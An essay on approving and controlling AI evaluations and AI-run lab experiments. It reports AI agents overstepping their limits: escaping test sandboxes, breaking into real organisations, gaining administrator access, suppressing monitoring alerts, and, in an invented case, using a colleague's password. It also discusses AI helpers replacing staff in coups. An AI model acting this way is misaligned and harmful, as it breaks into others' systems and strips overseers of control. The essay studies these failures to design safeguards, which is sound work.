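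An evaluation of hacking ability is easy to misjudge because it looks like a safety measure. Reviewers naturally focus on the result, which will help decide whether the company may release the model and with what safeguards. But the test itself can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because the people running it ask the model to attack things. They also don't yet know how capable the model is, so the containment has to be strong enough for the worst result they might get. Biological laboratories similarly handle an unidentified sample as if it were infectious.

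How to classify the evaluation depends on what the approver knew. If someone told them the sandbox was secure when it wasn't, the approval was based on false information, as with the live anthrax that Dugway certified as dead. If they knew about the weaknesses and approved it anyway, the approval was valid but the evaluation was reckless. An audit that checks only for missing signatures would pass the evaluation in both cases.

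### Evaluations at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic made a similar mistake. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, with the first break-in happening in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach real systems. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. According to NPR, Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

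These cases differ from the Hugging Face attack because a model in a misconfigured test may have no reason to think it has left the exercise. If it is told to break into a fictional company and the network leads to a real one, it can follow its instructions and still commit a real intrusion. Training the model to stay within its scope would not reliably prevent this because the error is in the test environment, so somebody has to check where the network leads before the test begins.

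Proper approval is harder to ensure when another organisation is involved. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations that summer, but it also paused some of its own higher-risk training environments, so it evidently didn't regard outside work as the only problem. When a partner builds the test environment, the developer's approver may have only the partner's statement that it is isolated. The partner may never have worked with a model this capable and may assume that the developer would have warned it if the usual precautions were too weak, so each can reasonably believe that the other has checked.

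The contract should therefore specify who tests the isolation, who watches the run, who can stop it, and who must warn an outside organisation if something goes wrong. The developer should do the final isolation test itself, because it knows the model and will be held responsible for what it does. Part of this test takes little effort. Before the run, a person inside the test environment can try to reach a harmless outside server that the developer controls. If the server responds, the run should not start. This check would catch many simple configuration errors, though it wouldn't have detected the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used.

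### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about their safety. Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment, "without proper oversight", to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

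A central question in the case may be whether the approver had been warned. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also mentions that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI knew about this at the time, whoever approved the July evaluation had good reason to doubt the sandbox. If OpenAI found out only later, the incident shows that its monitoring was poor but is weaker evidence that approving the evaluation was a mistake.

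The complaint alleges that OpenAI itself gave the state a count of more than 80 occasions in testing when its agents got out of its control. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from an agent sending a question to a public chatbot to one breaking into another company. Without a list of the incidents, the number is good evidence that agents repeatedly exceeded their limits, but weak evidence of how much harm they did.

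The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's early October report that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is a serious problem for any approval that depends on monitoring, because a log without alerts would no longer show that the agents had stayed within their limits.

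OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

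The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that it isn't alone, but they do less to defend the July evaluation. A problem that every developer shares may be hard to solve, yet a developer that knows about it has more reason to monitor a test closely. The defence therefore depends on how much OpenAI and its competitors knew before July, and Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions only after the Hugging Face attack.

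The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a legal claim over conduct that harms a community or many people. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. The state may count violations differently, but the penalties will probably matter less than the court orders it is seeking. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the orders would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments.

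Under such an order, OpenAI's managers could still decide which evaluations to run, but they could not lawfully approve one without the controls the court required. Both claims are still allegations, and no court has ruled on either.

### When an agent exceeds its task

Calling a project unsanctioned implies that a person failed to get permission. The term is harder to apply when people approved a task and an AI agent went beyond it. In a hypothetical case, an engineer has permission to let an agent repair a faulty program. The agent needs data that it can't open, so it uses a colleague's password that it finds in an old file and finishes the repair. Nobody approved the use of the password, and the engineer learns about it the next day.

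This could be the second kind of unsanctioned project, work outside its approved scope. The researcher who ordered HEK 293T under an approval for HEK 293 also exceeded her approval, whatever she intended. It makes little difference to the colleague whether a person or an agent used the password. This reading fits the Hugging Face attack even better, because hundreds of agents working together for more than two days look more like a project than a mishap. The reading is also useful because the company then has to stop and examine the work, even if the repair is excellent.

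When an AI agent exceeds its permissions without the engineer's knowledge, there is arguably nobody to hold to the rule. The agent has no job to lose, and it would be misleading to treat it as an employee who broke a promise. But the usual remedy, a quick way to ask for wider permission, can still work. Developers can train agents to stop and ask, and can block access until somebody answers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it tended to continue without asking.

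Calling the event an accident also has advantages. Nobody chose it, and people report accidents more readily when they don't expect to be accused. The word also directs attention to physical and technical causes, such as the password in the old file. However, most accidents don't involve something that looks for another way around when a barrier stops it. The word also becomes less convincing each time the same thing happens, because after dozens of incidents a company can expect some of its agents to exceed their limits, even if it can't say exactly what they will do next.

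The remaining possibility is a failure of approval. Whoever approved the repair should have asked what the agent could reach, as well as what it was supposed to do. This explanation puts responsibility on people who can change the next decision. But hindsight can make any breach look like something the approver should have foreseen. If every bad outcome counts as a failure of approval, the term no longer distinguishes a careless decision from a careful one that went wrong. A fair test is whether the approver had the relevant information before the run, or could have got it with reasonable effort.

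These readings are compatible because they describe different things. The agent acted outside the approved scope, so the company should stop and record the action. Whether the people involved had an accident or approved the work badly depends on what they knew and checked. In the invented example, an approver who never asked which files the agent could read made a poor decision, even though it did no harm.

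By this test, the Hugging Face attack was largely a failure of approval. OpenAI's researchers had considered closer monitoring important, but the evaluation went ahead without it. The incident that led to the September pause was closer to an accident at first, because OpenAI's safety case had accounted for a failure of the network controls and the monitoring raised an alert. The clearer failure came afterwards, when the run continued despite the alert.

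## Approving experiments that an AI system designs or runs

An experiment designed by an AI system needs two kinds of approval. A biosafety committee approves the protocol and expects the laboratory to follow it, while the AI company approves the model and what it may access. If the model rewrites the protocol after every round of results, the experiment soon no longer matches what the committee approved. The company's review may miss the problem too, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do much more once it is connected to laboratory robots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about both equipment and procurement systems, and concludes that governance has to extend beyond the model.

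Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *AI Can Design and Run Thousands of Lab Experiments Without Human Hands* that the rules for biological research don't account for AI-driven automation and that the rules for AI don't specifically address biology. This slightly overstates the gap, since a laboratory's biosafety rules apply to an experiment regardless of who or what designed it. But those rules are based on the assumption that a person wrote the protocol and will notice when it changes.

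### Cloning with Red Queen Bio

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, which describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The task for GPT-5, released that August, was to improve a cloning procedure, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria that copy the joined DNA. The pieces were the gene for a fluorescent protein and a widely used plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries the gene into the bacteria.

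In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction, 44 in all. Scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies and gave the best results to the model. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, which the scientists tested in a single round. The best joining reaction produced 2.6 times as many correct clones as the standard method, and combined with the best insertion method it produced 79 times as many. The scientists ran each version only once at first, and many of the leading reactions did less well when repeated. The final figures come from three independent repeats.

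OpenAI says that it chose a benign system, limited the task and worked in a tightly controlled setting. It also told the model not to use cell extracts, but does not explain whether this was for safety or scientific reasons. It does not say who approved the work, whether a biosafety committee reviewed it, or what would have made the team stop. A review would probably have been short for this gene and this plasmid.

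A scientist had to read each protocol to carry it out, which gave the experiment another control, though OpenAI treats it as only a practical matter. It is unclear whether that scientist could have refused a protocol, because OpenAI deliberately kept people out of the decisions so that it could measure what the model could do alone. Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails also built a robot that carries out protocols written in plain English. It yielded only about a tenth as many colonies as people did by hand, but with a better robot, nobody would need to read the protocols.

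### Automated experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger experiment, in which it connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. A cloud laboratory is an automated wet lab that people operate remotely through software. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of *E. coli* bacteria without growing the cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the lab tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates and that the cost fell by 40 per cent.

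*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a system in which GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with 78 different mixtures on each plate and four copies of each. Software checked each design and translated it into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly they glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next plates. Over six rounds in six months, the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

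The figure of 36,000 covers the whole project. GPT-5 designed 480 of the plates, with 29,527 mixtures according to the paper, but its figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. The difference hardly matters to the science, but a laboratory with permission for a fixed number of experiments would need a consistent count. The result calls for some caution because the two companies funded the work and Ginkgo sells the improved mixture, according to its press release on ManufacturingTomorrow. The preprint also had not been peer reviewed when Ginkgo announced it.

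People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, but Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' protocols and adjusted solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* concludes from these adjustments that the process was not purely autonomous. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new reagents, and staff bought those they could find on the market. Each purchase therefore went through a person, but the paper does not specify who agreed to it or whether they considered anything except availability.

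The software check compared each design with the inventory and with fixed limits on volume. Enough designs failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Two flawed plates still got through. On one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. On the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose. Both mistakes were harmless, and two in 480 is a good record. But the check was meant to establish that the robots could run a design and that it made scientific sense, and a dangerous design could meet both criteria.

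From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had a computer, internet access and the code of the software check. Smith and colleagues say this was meant to produce better designs, and the results did improve. For someone approving the system, this was a substantial change, and the paper doesn't mention who approved it. A model can be allowed to read the code that limits it without being allowed to alter that code, but the copy that makes the decision should run where the model can't reach it.

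The main text of the paper describes no biosafety review, though Ginkgo may well have had one, since cell-free work with a fluorescent protein is routine. OpenAI writes that it assesses the biosecurity implications through its Preparedness Framework, but The Decoder found no concrete measures beyond this statement. Outsiders therefore know almost nothing about who decided which feasible experiments were acceptable, although they know a good deal about how the companies kept the robots from running impossible ones.

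### What to approve

An approver could sign off on each experiment, on a bounded range of materials and procedures, or on the system that does the work.

Approving each experiment is the most familiar method, and it would have worked for Red Queen Bio, where scientists had ten reactions to read before each round. It would be impractical at Ginkgo's scale. Its 29,527 mixtures over six months, or about 125 working days, come to 236 a day, so a reviewer working eight hours a day would have about two minutes for each. NIH's committee in Frederick dealt with six registrations at its April meeting. At that rate, it would need more than 4,900 meetings to review every mixture.

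Approving whole plates looks more practical, at about four a day, but each approval would cover 78 mixtures. Only two of the 480 plate designs turned out to have fundamental flaws, so a reviewer who approved every plate without looking would have been right 99.6 per cent of the time. Few people would still be reading closely after a month of finding almost no flaws, so even a conscientious reviewer's signature would become a formality.

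An approver can set a bounded range of acceptable materials, quantities and procedures in advance, and the AI may try anything within it. Ginkgo already worked this way for engineering reasons. Its staff wrote the procedures, and GPT-5 could vary only the mixtures, within what Smith and colleagues call a "predefined operational envelope". A biosafety committee could add its own limits to the same software. But the range doesn't cover what else the model can do, such as sending an order to a supplier.

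Approval of an AI system names the model version, the software around it, the equipment and the permissions, and lapses when any of them changes. But it doesn't specify which experiments are acceptable. Approving a named system for a bounded range of experiments is therefore better than approving only the system or only the range, with a person still approving individual steps that could hurt someone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly recommends that automated laboratories use human authorisation at safety-critical stages, sandboxing, and logs that nobody can alter. The review finds that controls on agents and closed-loop systems are currently weak.

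### An example of a bounded approval

In an invented example, a company wants an AI model to find a cheaper mixture for making the same fluorescent protein. The biosafety officer and the person responsible for the model sign one approval, with these terms:

| Term | Limit | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| System | One model version, no internet access, no access to the limit-checking software | Any change requires an amendment |
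| Materials | 30 listed reagents and one DNA template, no living cells in the wells | Software rejects designs with anything else |
| Quantity | 20 microlitres per well, four plates a day, 100 plates in total | The robots' control software counts them |
| Purchasing | Up to $500 a week, only to restock listed items | A named employee places the orders |

A full plate then holds less than 8 millilitres and the whole project about three-quarters of a litre. The purchasing limit does little by itself, because the price of a vial is a poor guide to its danger. It mainly helps reveal when the project consumes more than it should. The limit has to cover all orders combined, because small orders add up, just as two small orders of a toxin can together exceed a legal threshold.

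The approval also contains stop conditions, which are events that halt the run until a person has reviewed it:

- a well without the DNA template glows, which suggests contamination or a wrong label;
- a whole plate produces no protein;
- three designs in a row break the same limit;
- the stock of a reagent falls faster than the designs can explain;
- the log stops recording.

Suppose that on the sixth day the model proposes a new sugar. The software rejects the design and adds the sugar to a list that the biosafety officer reads once a week. The officer can approve the sugar alone, as with a minor amendment at a university. On the ninth day, a plate produces no protein. The robots hold the next plate, and a technician finds that the model has confused two units and filled every well with sugar. The company loses an afternoon to the mistake, which only the result could reveal because all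 the ingredients and volumes were within the limits.

The stop should be automatic. In its last three rounds, the laboratory in Boston tested about 250 mixtures a day, so a faulty run could test another 500 over a weekend before anyone looked at the results. OpenAI's training run in September also showed that an alert isn't enough if staff are unsure who should act on it. The stop also has to be safe, because a robot that freezes while holding an open plate could cause a spill. In this example, the robots therefore finish and seal the current plate and don't start another.

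The biosafety officer can restart a run after contamination. If the model has repeatedly requested something outside its limits, the person responsible for the model should also have to approve the restart, since the biosafety officer can't be expected to know why the model makes those requests.

### GovAI's agenda

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 paper by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, includes stop conditions among its proposals. They argue that policymakers have concentrated on people who want to use AI to make weapons, and should pay more attention to accidents. AI will probably lead to more biological work by more people. Some of them will be what they call "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists or under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but lack the knowledge or equipment to work safely.

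Sudarshan and Hersman would require biosafety certificates or other assurances for access to AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. For self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and machines carry them out, they propose physical containment standards and guidance on when to halt an experiment for review. They also want insurers, funders and investors to take biosafety into account, and propose a registry of incidents and near misses.

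Making access to biological AI models conditional on biosafety oversight would be most useful where existing rules are weakest. If the developer of the best model required users to have a biosafety committee or something equivalent, a private company would need one to use the model, even if no rule obliged it to. An insurer or investor could have a similar influence on a company that doesn't care about federal grants.

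Containment standards work whatever experiment the model proposes. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for safer self-driving laboratories, includes air filters, ultraviolet sterilisation and pressure differences that keep air flowing from clean rooms towards contaminated ones. It also requires decontamination steps and has robots clean themselves between tasks. If an AI system chose a dangerous experiment in such a laboratory, these measures would make contamination less likely to spread through the building.

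A laboratory's rules may not cover the people who use it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. It reports proposals for cloud laboratories to verify their customers and form a security consortium, much as DNA suppliers have done. The owner of a cloud laboratory would then have to decide whether to serve a customer, as a DNA supplier does.

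### Access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI already makes access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, part of a series of models for biology and drug development, depend partly on how well its customers govern themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) explains that the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse to help with weapons. The "primary safeguard" is therefore control over who can use it. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access, but it doesn't run automatic filters to block dangerous answers in real time.

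Applicants must show a legitimate purpose, a credible use and secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Request access* page, they also need a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and one person accountable for safety. Applicants certify that their information is accurate, then verify their identity and give basic information about the business. The page does not mention a biosafety committee or certificate. The terms are closer to a check of corporate governance than to what GovAI has in mind, and a drug company with good computer security but careless laboratory practices might meet them.

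GPT-Rosalind-6, the newest version, was released on 30 October 2026. It uses the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra but has looser limits on what it answers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it refused 9.4 per cent of questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge, compared with 29.2 per cent for Astra. Customers must have a qualified person review its output before using it in experiments, publications or important decisions.

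This rule is sensible for a scientist who asks for advice a few times a day, but if a customer connected the model to a laboratory like Ginkgo's, the reviewer would again have two minutes per mixture. OpenAI could solve this by counting approval of a bounded set of experiments as the required review, provided that a qualified person had set the bounds and reviewed the experiments each time the system stopped. Otherwise, customers will have to decide what counts as review, and the busiest laboratories will have the strongest reason to choose a lenient definition.

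### Objections to conditional access and bounded approval

An assurance may be worth little. The developer wants customers and the customer wants the model, so neither gains much from a thorough inspection. An applicant can name an accountable person who has no power to stop an experiment. Even an accurate certificate only describes the laboratory on the day of the inspection. These weaknesses are serious when laboratories certify themselves, and He Jiankui's forged ethics approval shows how far a project can get when nobody checks its documents. They are less serious if an independent body issues the certificate and the developer confirms it with that body. A false statement also gives the developer clear grounds to cut off access, which would seriously disrupt a company that has built its research around the model.

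Stricter certificates would also put small laboratories at a greater disadvantage, because a laboratory of four people doesn't have the biosafety staff that a large drug company has. If the certificate costs too much, a small laboratory may turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without asking the developer. Its work would be no safer, and no developer could monitor it. OpenAI has created a separate route for academic laboratories at US universities, with its own eligibility and verification rules (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*), and offers eligible laboratories sponsored access (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). This reduces what they pay for the model but not what they pay for biosafety. Small laboratories could share a biosafety committee, and work like the fluorescent protein project should need no more than a short declaration. *Agentic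 Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests automated compliance checks for low-risk studies that follow a template, which could also reduce the burden.

Permitted steps can be dangerous in combination, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but together they give off toxic gas. A list of 30 reagents contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, even without considering quantities or the order of mixing. An expert could check the pairs in a few days but would have to rely on general rules for the rest. An AI system that tries thousands of mixtures is also more likely than a person to reach a combination that nobody considered.

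Living organisms make this harder because the danger can build up over time. If a system repeatedly treats bacteria with a drug and keeps the survivors, each day's work looks like the last, but the bacteria may become resistant. The invented approval keeps living cells out of the wells for this reason. If a project needs living cells, the approver should look closely at what the system has to optimise, since an aim such as "survives longer" can reveal more about the risk than the list of materials. Requiring human review after a fixed number of rounds would also limit how far the organisms can change unnoticed.

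A system could also cause harm by skipping a step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that an AI scientist trying to be efficient might omit safety tests in cells and go straight to animals. A list of permitted steps would not prevent this, because every step the system took could be on the list. The approval should therefore also name the required steps, and the software should block the animal experiment until the cell test results are in.

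## Separation of duties and the power to overrule

Software can enforce a required step only if the person who wants to skip it can't edit the software. Purchase forms and freezer lists have the same weakness. The usual remedy is to divide a sensitive action among different people. This works fairly well on researchers and laboratory managers, but less well on a company's leaders, who assign the parts and may be able to take them away.

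### What the terms mean

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person can request, approve, carry out and record it. The two-person rule is narrower and requires two people to be present or consent at the same time for a single step. In a US missile launch centre, for example, two officers have to turn their keys together. Independence means that a reviewer's pay, promotion and information do not depend on the person whose work they review.

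An organisation can have any of these without the others. Two technicians who open a freezer together follow the two-person rule even if both work for the scientist who wants the vial. An outside consultant may be fully independent and still do the whole review alone.

All three were missing in the case of Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom the US Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The arrangements were poor whether or not he was guilty. Ivins had made and stored the stock of spores that investigators traced, and he kept its records, so nobody else could say how much should be in the flask. He could work alone at night in the containment laboratory. He also advised the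 investigators on anthrax and gave them samples of his stock.

### Who should hold which role

For a hazardous material, the roles to separate are the requester, the approver, the person who receives the parcel and the person who keeps the inventory. For an AI system, they are the developer, the evaluator, the person who approves the release, and the operator, who can change the system while it runs. The table shows what can go wrong when one person holds two of these roles.

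| Roles that one person holds | What that person could do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Requester and approver | Buy something outside the protocol with a valid signature |
| Requester and receiver | Accept a larger delivery than the approval covers |
| Receiver and inventory keeper | Keep a vial that appears on no list |
| Developer and evaluator | Choose tests that the model is likely to pass |
| Evaluator and release approver | Count a doubtful result as a pass because the launch is due |
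| Release approver and operator | Alter the system after its approval |

Most laboratories already have the four people needed to handle each vial: a scientist, a biosafety officer, someone at the loading dock and a manager who looks after the freezers. The main drawback is that the scientist can't collect her own parcel outside working hours.

OpenAI planned a similar division for models in December 2023. According to MediaNama, OpenAI's Preparedness team would test a model and write a report, the Safety Advisory Group would review the report, and the leadership would decide. Such an approval is worth little if someone can alter the system's instructions afterwards, as happened with Grok. The operator should also be able to confirm that the model being deployed is the one the evaluator tested. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, makes this easy because changing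 even one number in the model changes the fingerprint.

OpenAI also has a form of the two-person rule against theft. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists "multi-party approval" among the access controls that protect the weights of unreleased models. This should stop a lone thief, but two people can agree to steal. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, warn in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) against assuming that insiders never conspire. Rotating the pairs helps because a thief then can't choose the second approver.

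### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer misses one bad request in ten. If a second reviewer is equally good and the two make their mistakes independently, a bad request has a 1 in 100 chance (0.1 × 0.1) of getting past both.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely that independent. Suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both of them. On those requests, which are 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the total, the second reviewer is no help at all. The remaining misses, 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent for each reviewer, still coincide only by chance. The joint miss rate is then about

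0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264,

or 2.6 in 100. A fairly modest shared cause has let through 26 bad requests instead of 10.

A third reviewer with the same weakness would bring the figure down only to about 21. Halving the share of misses due to the shared cause, to a tenth, would bring it down to 18 with just two reviewers. These numbers are illustrative, and if the shared cause had accounted for only a tenth of the misses to begin with, adding a third reviewer would have helped more than halving that share. A company should therefore ask how often its reviewers would fail together before it adds another.

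The most ordinary reason two reviewers miss the same problem is that they use the same form. If the form has no question about how much of a toxin the investigator already has, two careful people can approve an order that takes her over the legal threshold. Reviewers may also share a manager and know what the manager hopes to hear, or share a deadline that makes them both read quickly. And if both ask the same AI assistant to summarise a long safety case, and the summary leaves out a weak assumption, neither will see it. This last cause is easy to overlook because the reviewers may never have spoken to each other and will believe they worked independently.

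Most of the remedies are easy to adopt. One reviewer can work from the original test results while the other reads the application. At least one should read the safety case without an AI summary, and neither should see the other's verdict before giving their own. Giving the reviewers different managers is harder, because in most companies everyone ultimately reports to the same chief executive.

### Rules that leaders can change

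This leads to the main objection to internal controls, which runs as follows:

1. Internal controls get their authority from the company's senior leaders.
2. Those leaders can change the controls or override them.
3. Internal controls therefore can't reliably restrain senior leaders.

An override is a decision by someone senior to proceed despite a refusal or a missing approval. OpenAI's rules allow this, since the leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Changing the rules attracts less attention than overriding them. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and persuasion was one of the four categories scored, as MediaNama reported. The 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI now treats manipulation mainly as something to monitor after release, which may well be the better method. Still,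 OpenAI could now release a persuasive model that the old rules would have held back, and no one would have to override a decision to do so.

The claim about authority is weaker, because a company's board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the law binds leaders whether or not they consent. Much also depends on the word "reliably", since a control that leaders could override will still restrain one who is in a hurry, has the facts wrong or would rather not explain the decision. Most bad decisions probably come from leaders like these, though nobody has measured this. The objection still holds for a determined leader, unless somebody else has a power that the leader can't remove.

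### Board committees and written reasons

A board committee is the most natural candidate to hold the power to overrule. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its four leaders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the chief scientist and the head of security were also members. The committee was to advise the board on safety decisions, so at least three of its members were helping to examine their own work.

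OpenAI corrected this within four months. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* names the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, none of them an OpenAI executive. The company's leaders must brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

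This is an improvement, but the committee still gets most of its information from the people it oversees, and the disputes over GPT-4's approvals were about this kind of briefing. Directors' formal powers can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The committee may find its power to delay releases easier to use, because delaying one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. There is no well-known case of it delaying a release against the leadership's wishes.

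A company can also require written reasons for every override. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording these conditions is especially useful because later readers can check whether any of them has occurred. For example, if an executive approves internal use on the grounds that the model can't reach the internet, anyone with the file can see that the justification lapses once somebody connects it.

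The commitment covers the decision to accept a risk, but it is unclear whether the file must mention that the advisory group disagreed. The file should record that disagreement. The executive should sign the reasons before the work begins, and the person who refused should be able to add their own account. Written reasons won't stop anyone who is willing to sign them, and they do little good if nobody reads them. They work best when a copy goes directly to the board committee, so that it doesn't have to rely on a briefing.

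### Outside consent and legal duties

The objection fails for some materials. A chief executive who wants a select agent can overrule the biosafety officer but not the government, which has to approve the transfer.

Nothing comparable exists for most decisions about AI models. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 can't veto anything, and the company largely controls what they see. In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't cleared in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company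 before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

This arrangement is reasonable for a first attempt, and some limits are necessary when outsiders work near trade secrets. But it is weakest when a senior leader overrides a decision, because an employee worried about that is unlikely to use a procedure that informs the company first. The assessors do have some protection. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

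Giving outsiders a veto would answer the objection more fully, but they might be wrong, slow or too friendly with the company that pays them. Employees could also come to treat safety as the outsiders' job. It seems best to limit outside vetoes to a few decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as releasing a model's weights for anyone to download.

Legal duties bind a company's leaders even when nobody inside the company can overrule them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. No court has ruled on this, but if the state's argument succeeds, a company that publishes a rule and lets an executive ignore it could be liable for misleading the public.

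California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is more direct. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons within 30 days if they change it materially. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet this law. Leaders can still rewrite the rules, but they must explain material changes publicly. Each developer writes its own framework, though, so its lawyers have good reason to promise as little as possible. The fines are also small for companies this large, at no more than $1 million per violation.

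Courts and regulators usually act after the harm is done. Before then, the law mainly helps the person who has to refuse, because telling a chief executive "This would be illegal" is much stronger than saying "I disagree".

### Overrides without staff

An override also needs people to carry it out. An executive who wants to run a model without approval normally has to find an engineer who will start it, and the engineer can object, resign or tell the board. This check is informal, but it may restrain leaders more than any other control.

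AI could weaken separation of duties. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace those helpers. They are especially worried about systems that are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. They recommend, among other measures, that developers set rules for how their staff may use powerful models and check the models for hidden loyalties. The scenario is speculative, and a coup is much more extreme than a skipped safety review, but the same mechanism would work on a small scale in any company whose AI agents start training runs, change permissions and place orders.

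It would be sensible not to count an AI agent as the second person under a two-person rule, particularly if the first person can give it instructions. The log of what leaders tell the agents to do should also be held by someone those leaders can't dismiss on their own.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had a team to assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing.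 *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (Infobae, 2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

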